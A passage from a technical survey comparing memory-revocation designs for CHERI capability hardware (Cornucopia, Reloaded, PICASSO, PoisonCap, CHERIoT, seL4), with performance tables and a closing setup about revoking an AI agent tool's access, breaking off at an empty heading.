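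Accesses during this gap reach the old block, with its old contents, and do not affect anyone else's data. Xia and colleagues argue that such accesses rarely lead to security holes, and Filardo and colleagues consider the gap a tolerable trade-off for speed. However, the gap does hide bugs. The Cornucopia researchers noticed no problems when they started CheriBSD with a normal quarantine. Making every free trigger a sweep slowed the system but exposed short-lived use-after-free bugs in two standard programs, sh and cron.

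The gap matters more to an owner who wants to withdraw access than to a programmer who wants protection from bugs. CheriBSD's allocators leave a freed buffer's contents in place until reuse, so the text of letter.txt can still be read just after the buffer is freed, unless the program overwrites it first. CHERIoT's allocator can erase a block as part of free, since programs can no longer reach it.

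A CheriBSD program can also force a sweep. *Revocation APIs*, in CTSRD-CHERI's documentation, describes a call that returns only after the system has revoked all pointers to memory freed before the call, so the program can tell when access has ended. This was not possible in Hydra. The documentation discourages using the call outside testing and demonstrations because it can be very slow.

The guarantee holds even if an attacker controls how the program uses its pointers, but it depends on a correct kernel and allocator. It also depends on restricting access to the bitmap, because stale pointers would survive the sweep if one part of a program could clear another part's bits. Cornucopia has a mechanism that gives each allocator access only to the bits for its own memory. The experiments with Reloaded bypassed this mechanism for convenience, so they don't show how well the design protects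 allocators from one another.

The sweep cannot revoke addresses stored as plain integers. If a program uses such an address to look up information about a block, the lookup will return the old information after the address is reused for a different block. Cornucopia also does not cover the stack, where functions keep their local variables. CHERIoT protects the stack separately by preventing programs from storing pointers to it anywhere else.

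Reloaded's first implementation also had known bugs in handling pages that share physical memory, which can happen after a program creates a copy of itself. The benchmarks did not trigger these bugs. When the developers added Reloaded to CheriBSD, they fixed some of them and listed the rest as still to be fixed.

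## What do CHERI's sweeps cost, and can newer designs avoid them?

How often a sweep runs depends on how fast the program frees memory and how much freed memory the allocator may keep in quarantine:

sweeps per second = bytes freed per second ÷ (quarantine fraction × heap size)

The heap size includes the quarantine. Most CHERI experiments start a sweep when the quarantine reaches 25% of the heap, so a program with 300 MB of live data has a 400 MB heap when the sweep starts.

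Suppose this program frees 50 MB per second and the kernel can scan 1 GB per second. The 100 MB quarantine fills every two seconds, and the kernel sweeps each time it does. Scanning 400 MB takes 0.4 seconds, which keeps one processor core busy 20% of the time. If only half of the pages contain capabilities, the kernel can skip the others, and the figure drops to 10%.

The heap size doesn't affect that percentage, because a program with twice the heap needs half as many sweeps, but each one takes twice as long. With a quarantine of 25% of the heap, the kernel has to scan up to four bytes for every byte the program frees. A larger heap does lengthen pauses if the program has to stop for the whole sweep, as in CHERIvoke.

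In 2020, Filardo and colleagues measured how much a larger quarantine helps by replaying the allocations that the Chromium browser had made while loading 800 web pages. Raising the quarantine from 25% to 50% cut the number of sweeps from 1,751 to 552, but left half the heap waiting for reuse. The number fell by more than half because the heap grows along with the quarantine. They also reduced the number of sweeps without using more memory. When neighbouring freed blocks filled a whole page, the allocator returned the physical memory to the kernel and stopped counting that page towards the quarantine limit. This removed about a third of the sweeps at 25%, but required extra system calls.

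The formula also agrees with measurements on Morello. Filardo and colleagues recorded in 2024 how much memory each program freed there under Reloaded. With a quarantine of 25%, the number of sweeps should be four times the memory freed divided by the heap size.

| Workload | Average heap | Memory freed | Predicted sweeps | Measured sweeps | Sweeps per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| omnetpp (network simulator) | 365 MiB | 73.8 GiB | 828 | 827 | 0.88 |
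| xalancbmk (XML converter) | 625 MiB | 66.9 GiB | 438 | 426 | 0.57 |
| astar (path finding) | 235 MiB | 3.36 GiB | 59 | 39 | 0.15 |
| gRPC (requests between programs) | 340 MiB | 4.65 GiB | 56 | 54 | 1.54 |
| PostgreSQL (database server) | 23 MiB | 55.1 GiB | 9,800 | 10,072 | 14.8 |

The formula is far off only for astar. That program probably fills a second quarantine before the sweep of the first finishes, as it did in the 2020 tests on older hardware. By then the heap has grown, so each sweep handles more freed memory than the formula assumes.

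PostgreSQL needs by far the most sweeps because it keeps recycling a very small heap. Each sweep also has to cover more than the heap, since pointers may be anywhere in the program's memory. The quarantine averaged 5.6 MiB, less than 4% of the physical memory the server process was using, so the process had at least 140 MiB in use. About 15 times a second, the kernel had to check all of the process's pages that contained capabilities.

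### Run time and memory

The overheads in this section are relative to the same CHERI program without revocation. They don't include the overhead of CHERI's larger pointers and bounds checks.

"Cornucopia" reports a slowdown close to CHERIvoke's estimate of 4.7%, measured on a real CHERI processor, a dual-core prototype that ran at 50 MHz on an FPGA (a reprogrammable chip). The tests used eight programs from SPEC CPU2006, a standard set of processor benchmarks. Run time rose by 5.8% on average when the program had to stop and sweep its own memory, but by only 1.9% when most of the sweeping ran on the second core. The worst program was omnetpp, at 26.2% and 8.9% respectively.

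Peak memory use rose by 36% on average when the program did its own sweeping, and slightly more with the second core. This is close to the expected 33%, since a 100 MB quarantine adds a third to 300 MB of live data.

Sweeping causes only part of the slowdown. In a breakdown with smaller inputs, omnetpp ran 9.2% slower with the sweeps on the second core, and the quarantine itself caused 8.2 of those percentage points. Allocators normally reuse recently freed blocks first because these are likely to be in the processor's cache. The quarantine prevents this, so even an instant sweep would have sped up omnetpp only a little in this test. The quarantine's effect was much stronger with jemalloc, CheriBSD's standard allocator, than with snmalloc, the allocator used for Cornucopia's main results, because jemalloc relies more heavily on reusing recently freed blocks.

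These figures also exclude the overhead of erasing memory before reuse, although Cornucopia's security argument relies on the allocator doing this. Erasing blocks as they leave the quarantine increased run time by at most 1.0% but memory traffic by up to 21.6%. Erasing them when a program next asks for them increased run time by up to 3.3% and memory traffic by at most 1.1%.

Measurements on Morello are more realistic because it is a four-core processor that runs at 2.5 GHz. With a spare core for sweeping, Reloaded slowed xalancbmk by 29.4% and omnetpp by 23.1%. A rewritten version of Cornucopia slowed them by 29.7% and 24.8%, so the load barrier made little difference to total run time. Two of the eight SPEC programs, bzip2 and sjeng, never freed enough memory to need a sweep.

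The slowdown for omnetpp was thus more than twice as large on Morello as on the prototype. The processors and much of the software differed, so it is hard to say why. One likely reason is that the prototype's 50 MHz processor loses few cycles waiting for memory, so extra memory traffic slows it much less. If so, results from slow prototypes probably understate how much any design that increases memory traffic would slow a product.

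Reloaded adds less memory traffic than Cornucopia because it scans each page only once per sweep. It added 45% to omnetpp's traffic and 60% to xalancbmk's, compared with 50% and 68% for Cornucopia. The difference was greatest for PostgreSQL, where Reloaded added less than half as much traffic as Cornucopia, which seems to have scanned nearly every page twice. But Reloaded still increased PostgreSQL's traffic by 96%. CHERIvoke also scans each page once, but it added more traffic than Reloaded for PostgreSQL because it scans on the program's own core and pushes the program's data out of the cache.

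### Pauses

The three designs differ most in how long they stop the program. For PostgreSQL on Morello, the typical pause was 20 milliseconds with CHERIvoke and 6.2 milliseconds with Cornucopia. Reloaded's opening pause is usually far shorter than a millisecond, but PostgreSQL also spent about 0.86 milliseconds per sweep scanning pages it had tried to load pointers from.

Most database transactions ran without a pause, and response times were similar for all three designs up to about the 85th percentile. The slowest 1% of transactions took at least 27 milliseconds longer than the median with CHERIvoke, almost 10 with Cornucopia and 5.4 with Reloaded.

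The gRPC test was harder because the server used two cores and the sweeps had to share them. Throughput fell by nearly 13% with both Cornucopia and Reloaded. The 99th-percentile response time was 3.5 times normal with Cornucopia and twice normal with Reloaded. At the 99.9th percentile, it was nearly ten times normal with both designs, and some requests waited through two whole sweeps. The researchers suspect that the sweeping thread took processor time from the server, and that the allocator made the server wait whenever the second quarantine filled up. Giving the sweeping thread a lower priority might help with the first problem.

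Reloaded also had a few long pauses. Eight in the PostgreSQL tests lasted more than ten milliseconds, probably because the kernel had to wait for system calls to finish. These were rare among thousands of sweeps, but the short typical pause is not an upper limit.

### PICASSO gives every allocation an identifier

*PICASSO* (Gülmez, Sturm and colleagues, 2026) describes a processor that, when a program frees a block of memory, can disable all pointers to the block at once without finding them. The allocator can then reuse the memory immediately.

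Each heap capability carries a 21-bit identifier called a colour. It uses a field that CHERI otherwise uses for capability types, plus three spare bits. The processor has access to a validity table with one bit for each of the 2²¹ (about 2.1 million) identifiers, so the table takes 256 KiB per process.

For the spell checker's 64-byte buffer at 0x4000, this works as follows:

1. When the spell checker asks for the buffer, the allocator picks an unused identifier, such as 7000, marks it valid in the table and puts it in the capability. Every pointer that the program derives from this capability has the same identifier.
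2. Whenever the program reads or writes through one of these pointers, the processor looks up bit 7000. If the table marks the identifier as invalid, the access fails.
3. When the program frees the buffer, the allocator marks 7000 as invalid. All old pointers to the buffer stop working, wherever they are.
4. The allocator can give the same memory to a new owner at once, with identifier 7001. The old pointers still carry 7000, so they cannot reach the new owner's data.
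5. When less than 1% of the identifiers are left, the kernel sweeps memory and clears the tags of all capabilities with invalid identifiers. The allocator can then use those identifiers again.

The processor keeps recently used parts of the table in a small buffer that covers up to 8,192 identifiers, so it rarely has to fetch a bit from memory. When it does, it can request the bit and the data at the same time, but a write must wait until the check succeeds.

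Gülmez and colleagues built PICASSO on a single-core CHERI processor running at 25 MHz on an FPGA. They compared it with the allocator in CheriBSD 25.03, which is based on Reloaded and they call Cornucopia. Averages for SPEC are geometric means.

| Test | PICASSO | CheriBSD's allocator |
|---|---|---|
| SPEC, average run time | +5% | +11% |
| omnetpp, run time | +38% | +268% |
| SPEC, average peak memory | +8% | +34% |
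| SPEC, average memory traffic | +21% | +65% |
| SQLite database, average run time | +8% | +11% |
| SQLite, slowest phase | +12% | +62% |
| PostgreSQL, throughput | −6.2% | −23.1% |
| gRPC, throughput | −3% | −15.6% |

A single core puts sweeping at a disadvantage, because the program has to stop while the kernel scans. Gülmez and colleagues acknowledge this and include results for CheriBSD's allocator with a second core. The second core reduces the allocator's average slowdown on SPEC to 8% and its slowdown on omnetpp to 90%, which is still worse than PICASSO on one core. But 90% is about four times the slowdown Reloaded caused for the same program on Morello. The two tests used different inputs, processors and allocators, so PICASSO's lead in this table may not carry over to a fast processor with snmalloc.

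In the SQLite test, PICASSO's overhead is steady because each access adds a little. CheriBSD's allocator adds only slightly more overhead overall, but it comes in bursts when a sweep runs. The allocator needed 272 sweeps for this test, while PICASSO needed none.

PICASSO's sweeps follow a different formula because PICASSO runs out of identifiers rather than memory. The number of sweeps is roughly the number of allocations divided by the number of identifiers each sweep recovers. In omnetpp, a sweep recovered about 80% of the identifiers, or 1.7 million. The program made 129.6 million allocations, so the formula gives about 77 sweeps. The researchers counted 76, compared with 2,792 for CheriBSD's allocator.

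This makes PICASSO best for programs that free large blocks. In the earlier example, a program with a 400 MB heap needed a sweep after freeing 100 MB. If its blocks average 60 bytes, 100 MB is about 1.7 million blocks, and PICASSO would sweep about as often as Reloaded. With a larger heap or smaller blocks, it would sweep more often. Gülmez and colleagues expect PICASSO's advantage to grow as programs allocate and free more, but their tests were far from the point where the two sweep equally often. In omnetpp, CheriBSD's allocator swept after only about 46,000 allocations.

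Blocks still in use also need identifiers, so a program with more than about two million live blocks would run out of identifiers, and a sweep could not recover any. Gülmez and colleagues say the system could then fall back to Cornucopia's method for the remaining blocks, which would bring back the quarantine for those blocks.

The check also added a stage to the processor's handling of memory accesses, which slowed the CoreMark benchmark by between 3.7% and 6.1% even when the program had no coloured capabilities. The designers regard this slowdown as a flaw of the prototype that a better implementation could remove. The processor also needed 4.7% more logic and 6.2% more registers.

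In return, PICASSO caught every faulty program in 1,385 test cases for use-after-free and double-free bugs from the Juliet suite of the US standards institute NIST. In its normal configuration, CheriBSD's allocator caught none of the use-after-free cases, because those programs used the freed memory before a sweep had run.

On a processor with several cores, however, access may not end immediately. Each core has its own buffer of validity bits, so one core may still have the old value after another has freed the block. In the current design, every core has to execute a special instruction to guarantee that it uses the new value. The designers suggest hardware that would send the change to all cores, but they haven't built it. PICASSO also doesn't erase freed memory. Because the allocator can reuse a block at once, it has to clear the text of letter.txt before the next owner receives the memory.

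### PoisonCap marks the freed memory itself

*PoisonCap* (Wang, Rugg and colleagues, 2026) also ends access as soon as a program frees a block, but without a table. Its allocator overwrites the freed block with markers called poison capabilities. These have CHERI's validity tag, so a program cannot forge them, and they prevent access to the memory they occupy.

The allocator fills the spell checker's buffer with four 16-byte markers, each recording the buffer's bounds, 0x4000 to 0x403F. When the program reads through an old pointer, the processor fetches the memory as usual and finds a marker instead of text. It compares the pointer's bounds with those in the marker, and the read fails because the pointer's bounds are no wider than the buffer. The allocator can still use the memory because its own capability covers a larger part of the heap.

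This comparison also helps the many large programs that get big blocks from the system's allocator and hand out smaller pieces internally. Cornucopia cannot detect when such a program frees one of those pieces. With PoisonCap, the program can mark a piece as freed while its own capability for the big block keeps working. Wang and colleagues showed this with one of SQLite's internal allocators. This resembles revocation in seL4, where a program revokes what it has derived from a capability and keeps the original, except that PoisonCap has no tree of derived capabilities and relies only on bounds.

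Freed blocks still go into quarantine, and the kernel still has to sweep before the allocator can reuse them. If a block were reused before the sweep, the new owner's data would overwrite the markers and the old pointers would work again. The markers can replace the bitmap during a sweep, since the kernel can check for a marker at the lower bound of each capability it finds. But the prototype for this works only if the system never swaps memory to disk and never maps memory with capabilities at two addresses, so the main speed tests used the old bitmap.

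Wang and colleagues ran the SPEC programs and seven multi-threaded programs from the PARSEC benchmark suite on a two-core CHERI processor at 25 MHz, again on an FPGA. PoisonCap was about as fast as Reloaded on PARSEC. On SPEC it was about as fast as Reloaded with erasing, and slightly faster on average. The comparison with erasing seems fair, because a safe allocator has to overwrite freed memory anyway, and PoisonCap writes markers where Reloaded would write zeros. The processor needed only 1.1% more logic and 2.2% more registers.

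The markers both reduce and increase memory traffic. The processor discards cache lines that contain only markers before other lines, which leaves more room for live data. This reduced the traffic overhead by 2.3% on average. But CHERI processors store validity tags in a compressed form that works best when few words are tagged, and PoisonCap fills freed memory with tagged words. The kernel also has to inspect these words during a sweep. Some programs, such as bzip2, were slightly slower as a result.

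PoisonCap stopped all the use-after-free bugs in the Juliet tests, but a bug can still go unnoticed when a program writes through an old pointer. The processor cancels the write without reporting an error. If the program reads the same address immediately afterwards, it may get back the value it tried to write, because the processor can pass on that value before the check has taken place. The write never reaches memory, so it cannot damage a later owner's data.

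### Should the processor check every access?

Gülmez and colleagues argue that CHERI's designers went too far in avoiding lookup tables altogether. Their design, PICASSO, brings back a lookup table only for heap memory, and the table stores only one bit for each allocation.

That bit lets CHERI disable every copy of a capability with one change in a table, as EROS could. The EROS kernel followed the table entry to find the object, but a PICASSO pointer still contains the address, so the processor can start fetching the data without waiting for the table. This avoids much of the delay that CHERI's designers were worried about.

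PICASSO's identifiers eventually run out, as the allocation counts in KeyKOS and EROS do. In KeyKOS, that took months even in the worst case. In PICASSO, all of a process's allocations share one set of identifiers. Gülmez and colleagues estimate that PostgreSQL, on a processor as fast as Morello, would need a sweep every two and a half minutes, compared with every 71 milliseconds under Cornucopia. More identifiers would make sweeps less frequent but would also need a larger table, which would reach 16 GiB with 37-bit identifiers.

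Wang and colleagues object that PICASSO's cores have to share a large table, and that keeping every core up to date takes a lot of work. They describe the table as system-wide, although PICASSO has one for each process. The objection still applies to a program that runs on several cores at once, and PICASSO's tests don't measure this effect because they used a single core. PoisonCap avoids the problem because its markers are in ordinary memory, which the cores already keep consistent. But it doesn't reduce the number of sweeps, and a program like PostgreSQL would still need about 15 a second.

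A third proposal lies between the two. In their 2024 paper on Reloaded, Filardo and colleagues suggest combining CHERI with memory colouring, which some processors already offer. Each small piece of memory and each pointer has a colour. When the program frees memory, the allocator changes that memory's colour so that old pointers no longer match. The usual four bits give 16 colours, and the allocator can keep reusing a block until the block has gone through all of them. Only then does the block have to go into quarantine, so freed memory would build up there about 16 times more slowly. The researchers think this could cut the overhead of revocation to a tenth, but according to Gülmez and colleagues nobody has a practical implementation yet.

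The teams behind these designs overlap. Jonathan Woodruff of Cambridge is an author of every paper from CHERIvoke to PoisonCap, including PICASSO. Gülmez and colleagues present their design as an addition to Reloaded, since it uses the same load barrier when it has to sweep. RISC-V International, which maintains the RISC-V processor standard, is preparing a CHERI extension that includes a version of this barrier, so the first standard CHERI processors are likely to include sweeps.

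Sweeping is probably the best choice for a program that rarely frees memory, because it adds almost no overhead until a sweep is due. PICASSO makes the most sense for servers that constantly recycle memory and have to respond quickly. An owner who needs access to end as soon as memory is freed could use either of the 2026 designs, and PoisonCap also destroys the old contents. Both exist only as prototypes that run a hundred times slower than Morello, so their overhead on a fast processor is still unknown.

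| Design | What it stores | Check on an ordinary access | When access ends | Sweeps | Cost in run time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHERIvoke (2019) | Bitmap of freed memory | None | At the next sweep | Whenever the quarantine is full | 4.7% on average | Simulated: an estimate from an Intel processor |
| Cornucopia (2020) | Bitmap | None | By the end of the next sweep | Same | 1.9% on average, 8.9% at worst, with a second core | 50 MHz FPGA |
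| Reloaded (2024) | Bitmap and one bit per page | None, except when loading pointers during a sweep | At the start of the next sweep | Same | 29.4% at worst, with a spare core | Morello, 2.5 GHz |
| CHERI with memory colouring | A colour in each pointer and each piece of memory | Colours must match | At the free | Only for blocks that have used all their colours | Not measured | Proposal |
| PICASSO (2026) | An identifier in each heap pointer and a table of validity bits | The identifier must be valid | At the free, but possibly later on other cores | When identifiers run low | 5% on average, 38% at worst | 25 MHz FPGA with one core; conference paper |
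| PoisonCap (2026) | Markers in freed memory | The memory must not hold a marker that applies to the pointer | At the free | Whenever the quarantine is full | About the same as Reloaded with erasing | 25 MHz FPGA with two cores; preprint |

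## Can CHERI withdraw memory from one program while others keep it?

The CHERI designs from CHERIvoke to PoisonCap disable pointers based on the memory they point to, regardless of which program holds them. This is enough to handle use-after-free bugs, but it doesn't let an owner withdraw memory from one program while another keeps it.

The problem is worst for compartments, which are parts of one program that share an address space but are isolated from each other. *Software Compartmentalization Trade-Offs* (2023) describes a design in which two capabilities restrict which code and data each compartment can reach. A compartment can lend another one a single data structure by passing it a further capability, without copying any data.

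Suppose the editor, the spell checker, the dictionary and the printing program are four compartments. The editor holds some text from letter.txt in the 64-byte buffer at 0x4000, and has given the spell checker and the printing program a pointer each. The two pointers can carry different permissions. Vinyl Cache's *How Varnish met CHERI 4/N* demonstrates this with a short C program in which writing to an array works through one pointer and crashes through another. So the editor can let the printing program write to the buffer and the spell checker only read it, but it has to decide this when it hands out the pointers.

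The editor can free the buffer to withdraw the spell checker's access, but the next sweep disables the editor's pointer as well as the spell checker's. PICASSO has the same limit, because both pointers carry the buffer's identifier.

The kernel could instead search only the spell checker's memory for pointers to the buffer, but it would miss any pointer that the spell checker had passed to the dictionary. Compartments may also share a heap or a stack, so it isn't always clear whose memory to search. The revocation calls that CTSRD-CHERI describes for CheriBSD work on freed memory and don't offer this kind of search.

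### Separate copies and second mappings

The simplest way round the problem is to give each recipient its own copy of the text. The copies have different addresses, so the editor can free the spell checker's copy without affecting the printing program. The sweep also disables any pointer to that copy that the spell checker has passed on. The editor can overwrite the copy with zeros before freeing it, which protects the text even before the sweep.

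The drawbacks are the same as for duplicate pages in seL4. They hardly matter for 64 bytes, but they would matter for a large document that several compartments are editing.

Alternatively, the editor can ask the operating system to map one physical page at two addresses:

```
Physical page with the text of letter.txt
├─ address 0x40000   used by the printing program
└─ address 0x80000   used by the spell checker and the dictionary
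```

CHERI's bounds refer to these virtual addresses, so the two groups now hold different pointers. To cut off the spell checker, the editor removes the mapping at 0x80000. Any access through the old pointers then fails, including the dictionary's, while the printing program keeps reading at 0x40000. The system must not reuse the addresses starting at 0x80000 until a sweep has cleared the old pointers. This resembles KeyKOS, where an owner can put a separate node on each program's path to a page.

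Using page tables this way requires a system call for each grant and each withdrawal, and a separate range of addresses for each recipient. A mapping covers at least a whole page, typically 4,096 bytes, so a 64-byte buffer may have to move to a page of its own. CHERIoT's small processors don't have page tables, so they can't use this method.

### Sealed handles

The editor can also keep the buffer to itself and give out sealed capabilities. A program can store a sealed capability and pass it on, but cannot change it or use it to reach memory unless it has the authority to unseal it.

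CHERIoT lets any compartment build its own handles in this way, as Chisnall, in *CHERIoT Programmers' Guide*, explains. The editor could use them as follows:

1. It creates a sealing key, which gives it the authority to seal and unseal its handles.
2. For each recipient, it makes a small record that points to the buffer, and hands out a sealed pointer to that record.
3. When the spell checker wants some text, it calls the editor with its handle. The editor unseals the handle, checks the record, and copies the text into memory that the spell checker has supplied.
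4. To withdraw access, the editor marks the spell checker's record as closed. Later calls with that handle fail, whichever compartment makes them.

The record acts as a forwarding object, so the editor can cut off the spell checker and the dictionary together while the printing program keeps its own handle. This works as long as the editor never returns a direct pointer to the buffer.

The main drawback is that every read requires a call to another compartment, which is what Redell disliked about caretaker programs. Requesting a paragraph at a time instead of a character reduces the number of calls. The check itself is fast. Chisnall estimates that removing a permission from a handle, including unsealing and resealing it, takes around a dozen instructions and one memory read.

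An owner with many recipients could also revoke their access by group. *Secure Abstraction with Code Capabilities* (2012), which deals with capabilities made from signed certificates, proposes keeping one version number per group for each object. If the editor put such a number in its handles, it could cut off a group by raising that group's current number.

### Lending memory for a single call

Often the editor only needs to lend the buffer for the length of one call. CHERI's local capabilities suit this because a program can hold them in registers but can store them in memory only through a capability with "write-local" permission. If the spell checker has no memory with that permission, it cannot keep the borrowed pointer after it returns. The editor clears the registers before it calls the spell checker again and does not have to search memory for copies.

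The difficulty is the stack, which must have write-local permission because a program has to save its registers there. During the first call, the spell checker can save the borrowed pointer in the unused part of the stack. On the second call, it receives that part again and can read the pointer back.

Skorstengaard, Devriese and Birkedal, in *Reasoning About a Machine with Local Capabilities*, study a calling convention that closes this gap by erasing the unused stack. For *n* calls in a row, with *m* bytes of unused stack and *c* bytes in the caller's own part, the caller erases

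*nm* + *m* + *c* bytes.

With 1 MiB of unused stack, a hundred calls mean erasing about 101 MiB.

*Efficient and Provable Local Capability Revocation using Uninitialized Capabilities* (Georges, Guéneau and colleagues, 2021) reduces this to *c* bytes, however many calls there are. It uses a new kind of capability that the technical report *Uninitialized Capabilities* (Huyghebaert, Van Strydonck and colleagues, 2020) had described. An uninitialized capability has a current address within its bounds. The program can read and write below that address, but can only write at or above it. Each write at the current address moves it up one place, and the program has no other way to raise it.

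Suppose the unused stack starts at 0x7000, and the spell checker saved the borrowed pointer at 0x7100 during the first call.

1. For the second call, the editor passes an uninitialized stack capability whose current address is 0x7000.
2. The spell checker tries to read 0x7100. The read fails because 0x7100 is above the current address.
3. The spell checker writes its way up from 0x7000 until it has passed 0x7100. It can now read that address, but it has overwritten the pointer.

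The editor still has to erase every part of the stack that it has written to before it returns to its own caller.

Georges and colleagues checked their proofs with the Coq proof assistant. Their central theorem is that any code that starts with only safe capabilities, even an attacker's, can never gain more authority than those capabilities allow. They applied the theorem to a small test program that sets a private variable to 0, calls unknown code, sets the variable to 1, calls the unknown code again, and checks that the variable is still 1. They proved that the check never fails, even if the unknown code tries to reach the variable or return to the wrong caller.

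The result depends on several assumptions:

- The proof is about a simplified machine based on CHERI, with one set of registers, so it doesn't cover threads running in parallel.
- The stack is the only memory with write-local permission. Otherwise the editor would have to find and erase the other places too.
- Memory starts in the right state, with the trusted code in place, and that code follows the calling convention.
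- The theorem doesn't promise that the unknown code will ever return.

The last point matters most for revocation because the borrower keeps access until it finishes, even if the owner wants to revoke it sooner. A spell checker that never returns can keep using the buffer until somebody stops its thread.

The researchers also added uninitialized capabilities to a simulator of a CHERI processor and tried the convention on assembly programs they had modified by hand. This shows that the design fits CHERI, but a simulator cannot show how fast it would run. In 2021, CheriBSD used local capabilities only to limit accidental leaks of stack pointers and never passed them to another compartment. Georges, Trieu and Birkedal later proposed "directed" capabilities in *Le Temps des Cerises* to make the convention more efficient.

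*FRESCO* (Gülmez, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) ties access to the lender's function instead of the borrower's. Its processor gives a function's stack memory one of PICASSO's identifiers and invalidates that identifier when the function returns. Pointers into that memory then stop working, even if a borrower has stored them in the heap or passed them to another thread. An editor could copy text into a local variable, lend it, and end all access to that copy by returning. The slowdown was about 4% on SPEC and 10–14% on the SQLite and PostgreSQL databases. But all pointers into one function's stack memory share an identifier, so *FRESCO* also cannot withdraw that memory from one borrower while another keeps it.

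### CHERIoT's rules for lending

CHERIoT applies several of these ideas in a working system. A compartment's global variables are private unless it passes a pointer to them in a call or a return value, and it can make that pointer read-only first. Developers can also declare objects that several compartments share, with different permissions for each compartment. They set these permissions when they build the firmware, so the owner cannot use them to withdraw one compartment's access while the device is running.

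CHERIoT uses a "global" permission to distinguish ordinary pointers from local ones. If the editor removes this permission before lending a pointer, the spell checker can save the pointer on the stack but not in its global variables or on the heap.

Compartments called on the same thread share one stack, so CHERIoT has the same problem with leftover pointers. The switcher, the trusted code that handles calls between compartments, therefore erases stack memory. The processor records how far down the stack a program has written, so the switcher can skip the rest. The time spent erasing depends on how much of the stack the programs have used, not on its full size. This method requires no new kind of capability.

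The owner of heap memory cannot always withdraw it from other compartments. If another thread frees a buffer while the spell checker is reading it, the spell checker will crash. To prevent this, a compartment can "claim" a heap object, which stops the allocator from releasing it. An "ephemeral" claim lasts until the compartment's next call to another compartment.

Claims protect the borrower but let the borrower delay revocation, because pointers to the buffer remain valid until the allocator releases the buffer. According to Chisnall, a compartment cannot claim an object through a pointer that lacks the global permission. An owner that may want a heap buffer back should therefore remove that permission from the pointer before lending the buffer.

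### Files and sockets

A sweep doesn't withdraw access to open files, network sockets or other resources that the kernel manages. On CheriBSD, as on other UNIX systems, programs reach these through file descriptors, which are integers that refer to entries in a kernel table. Chisnall points out that file descriptors are capabilities too, because a program can reach the disk or the network only by presenting a valid one. But because they are stored in a program's memory as ordinary integers, they have no validity tag that a sweep could clear.

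CTSRD-CHERI further restricts CheriBSD's revocation calls to memory from malloc. Other allocators, such as the one for memory that a program maps directly, may handle revocation differently.

Suppose the editor has opened letter.txt as descriptor 5 and the spell checker can make system calls. After the editor frees its buffer, the spell checker can read the file again. If the editor closes descriptor 5, every compartment that relies on that number loses the file, because the compartments share one descriptor table, but a duplicate descriptor would still work. The kernel may also give the number 5 to the next file the program opens, and a compartment that kept the number could then read that file.

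A trusted compartment could hold the descriptors and give the others sealed handles. This works only if the others cannot make system calls themselves.

### Hardware that tracks derivation or ownership

*Capstone* (2023) proposes a processor in which revocation follows derivation, as it does in seL4. The processor has linear capabilities, which a program can move but not copy. The editor creates a revocation capability from its linear capability for a buffer, then lends the linear one to the spell checker and keeps the other. The processor records the relationship between the two in a tree. When the editor uses the revocation capability, the linear capability stops working, whichever program holds it. The spell checker can do the same before lending the buffer to the dictionary, and the editor can revoke the spell checker's revocation capability too.

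This gives an intermediary the control that Redell wanted. But because nobody can copy a linear capability, the spell checker and the printing program would have to take turns with the buffer. Gülmez, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) also object in *PRISM* that the tree adds significant overhead and that Capstone has no hardware implementation.

PRISM revokes memory by enclave. An enclave is a protected part of a program whose memory even the operating system cannot read. Every capability for an enclave's memory carries the enclave's number, called a hue.

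1. When a program creates an enclave, a small trusted monitor gives it an unused hue, such as 3. The monitor records the enclave's physical memory under that hue in a hardware table.
2. On every access to that memory, the processor checks that the capability has hue 3 and that the enclave is running.
3. When the program destroys the enclave, the monitor erases its memory, removes the table entry and retires hue 3. Every capability with that hue stops working, wherever it is.
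4. Before the monitor can use hue 3 again, it has to sweep the whole system and clear the tags of the old capabilities.

PRISM supports 63 enclaves at once by default. The monitor sweeps only when unused hues run low, but in the prototype all other software has to stop during the sweep.

If the spell checker runs in an enclave with its own copy of the text, the editor can destroy the enclave and the copy with it, while the printing program carries on. This is similar to destroying a space bank in EROS. Destroying the enclave doesn't solve the problem of the shared buffer, because the hue identifies the enclave that owns the memory, not the borrower. The request to destroy an enclave also goes through the operating system. PRISM is meant to keep an enclave's contents secret from a hostile operating system, but it doesn't guarantee that such a system will pass the request on.

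Gülmez and colleagues tested PRISM on a single-core processor running at 25 MHz on an FPGA. Three applications written for Intel's enclaves ran at most about 15% slower on PRISM than on PICASSO without an enclave. Creating an enclave took 15.6 to 17.3 seconds, and destroying one took 1.0 to 1.7 seconds, mostly spent removing its page-table entries. PRISM needed 15.6% more logic than the plain CHERI processor. At these speeds, PRISM suits a tool that runs for a whole session better than one that needs a buffer briefly.

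### seL4 on CHERI processors

seL4 can remove a page from one program's address space, and CHERI can protect objects within that space, so it is natural to combine them. The work on this is at an early stage.

*Experience of running hybrid CHERI userspace on seL4* (2023), which describes a port to Morello, reports that the developers considered representing seL4's capabilities with CHERI's but decided against it. The current project, CHERI-seL4, also keeps the two kinds separate. Almatary's announcement of the prototype, *Experimental prototype of CHERI-enabled seL4 is released*, presents CHERI as a complement to the isolation that seL4 enforces with page tables and its own capabilities.

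With both seL4 and CHERI in place, revocation could work in two layers. Suppose the spell checker and the printing program are separate seL4 programs that have each mapped the page with letter.txt. A supervisor that controls the spell checker's table deletes the capability for the page from it, and seL4 removes the spell checker's mapping. The spell checker's CHERI pointers to the page still have their tags, but they no longer reach the text. The printing program keeps its own mapping. As with seL4 alone, the supervisor would have to find any copy of the capability that the spell checker had given to the dictionary.

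If the spell checker later maps another page at the same address, its old pointers will work again and lead to the new page. A sweep inside the spell checker would prevent this, but CHERI-seL4 does not have one yet. According to the University of Cambridge's *CHERI-seL4*, programs that run directly on the kernel have bounds protection but not temporal safety or compartments, because the runtime software these two features need is not available. A guest operating system such as CheriBSD can use both when it runs in a virtual machine on seL4.

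The CHERI Alliance (2025) reported in April that developers had submitted their kernel changes to the seL4 project. The University of Cambridge still describes CHERI-seL4 as experimental, not formally verified and not part of the main version of seL4. The developers are keeping their kernel changes small, partly to make verification easier. A more thorough version would use CHERI pointers throughout the kernel, but according to a presentation on the seL4 website, this would change how the kernel stores its own capabilities, enlarge most kernel objects and break the existing proofs.

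## How do the three approaches compare when the same tool loses its access?

Suppose a program, here called the session, runs an AI agent's tools. The session starts a tool that converts documents and gives the tool a channel to a file service and a shared 64 MiB buffer. The tool starts a helper and passes on copies of its capabilities until the tool and helper hold 200 capabilities between them. After the conversion, the session needs to end their access to the files and the buffer but keep its own.

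### The tool on seL4

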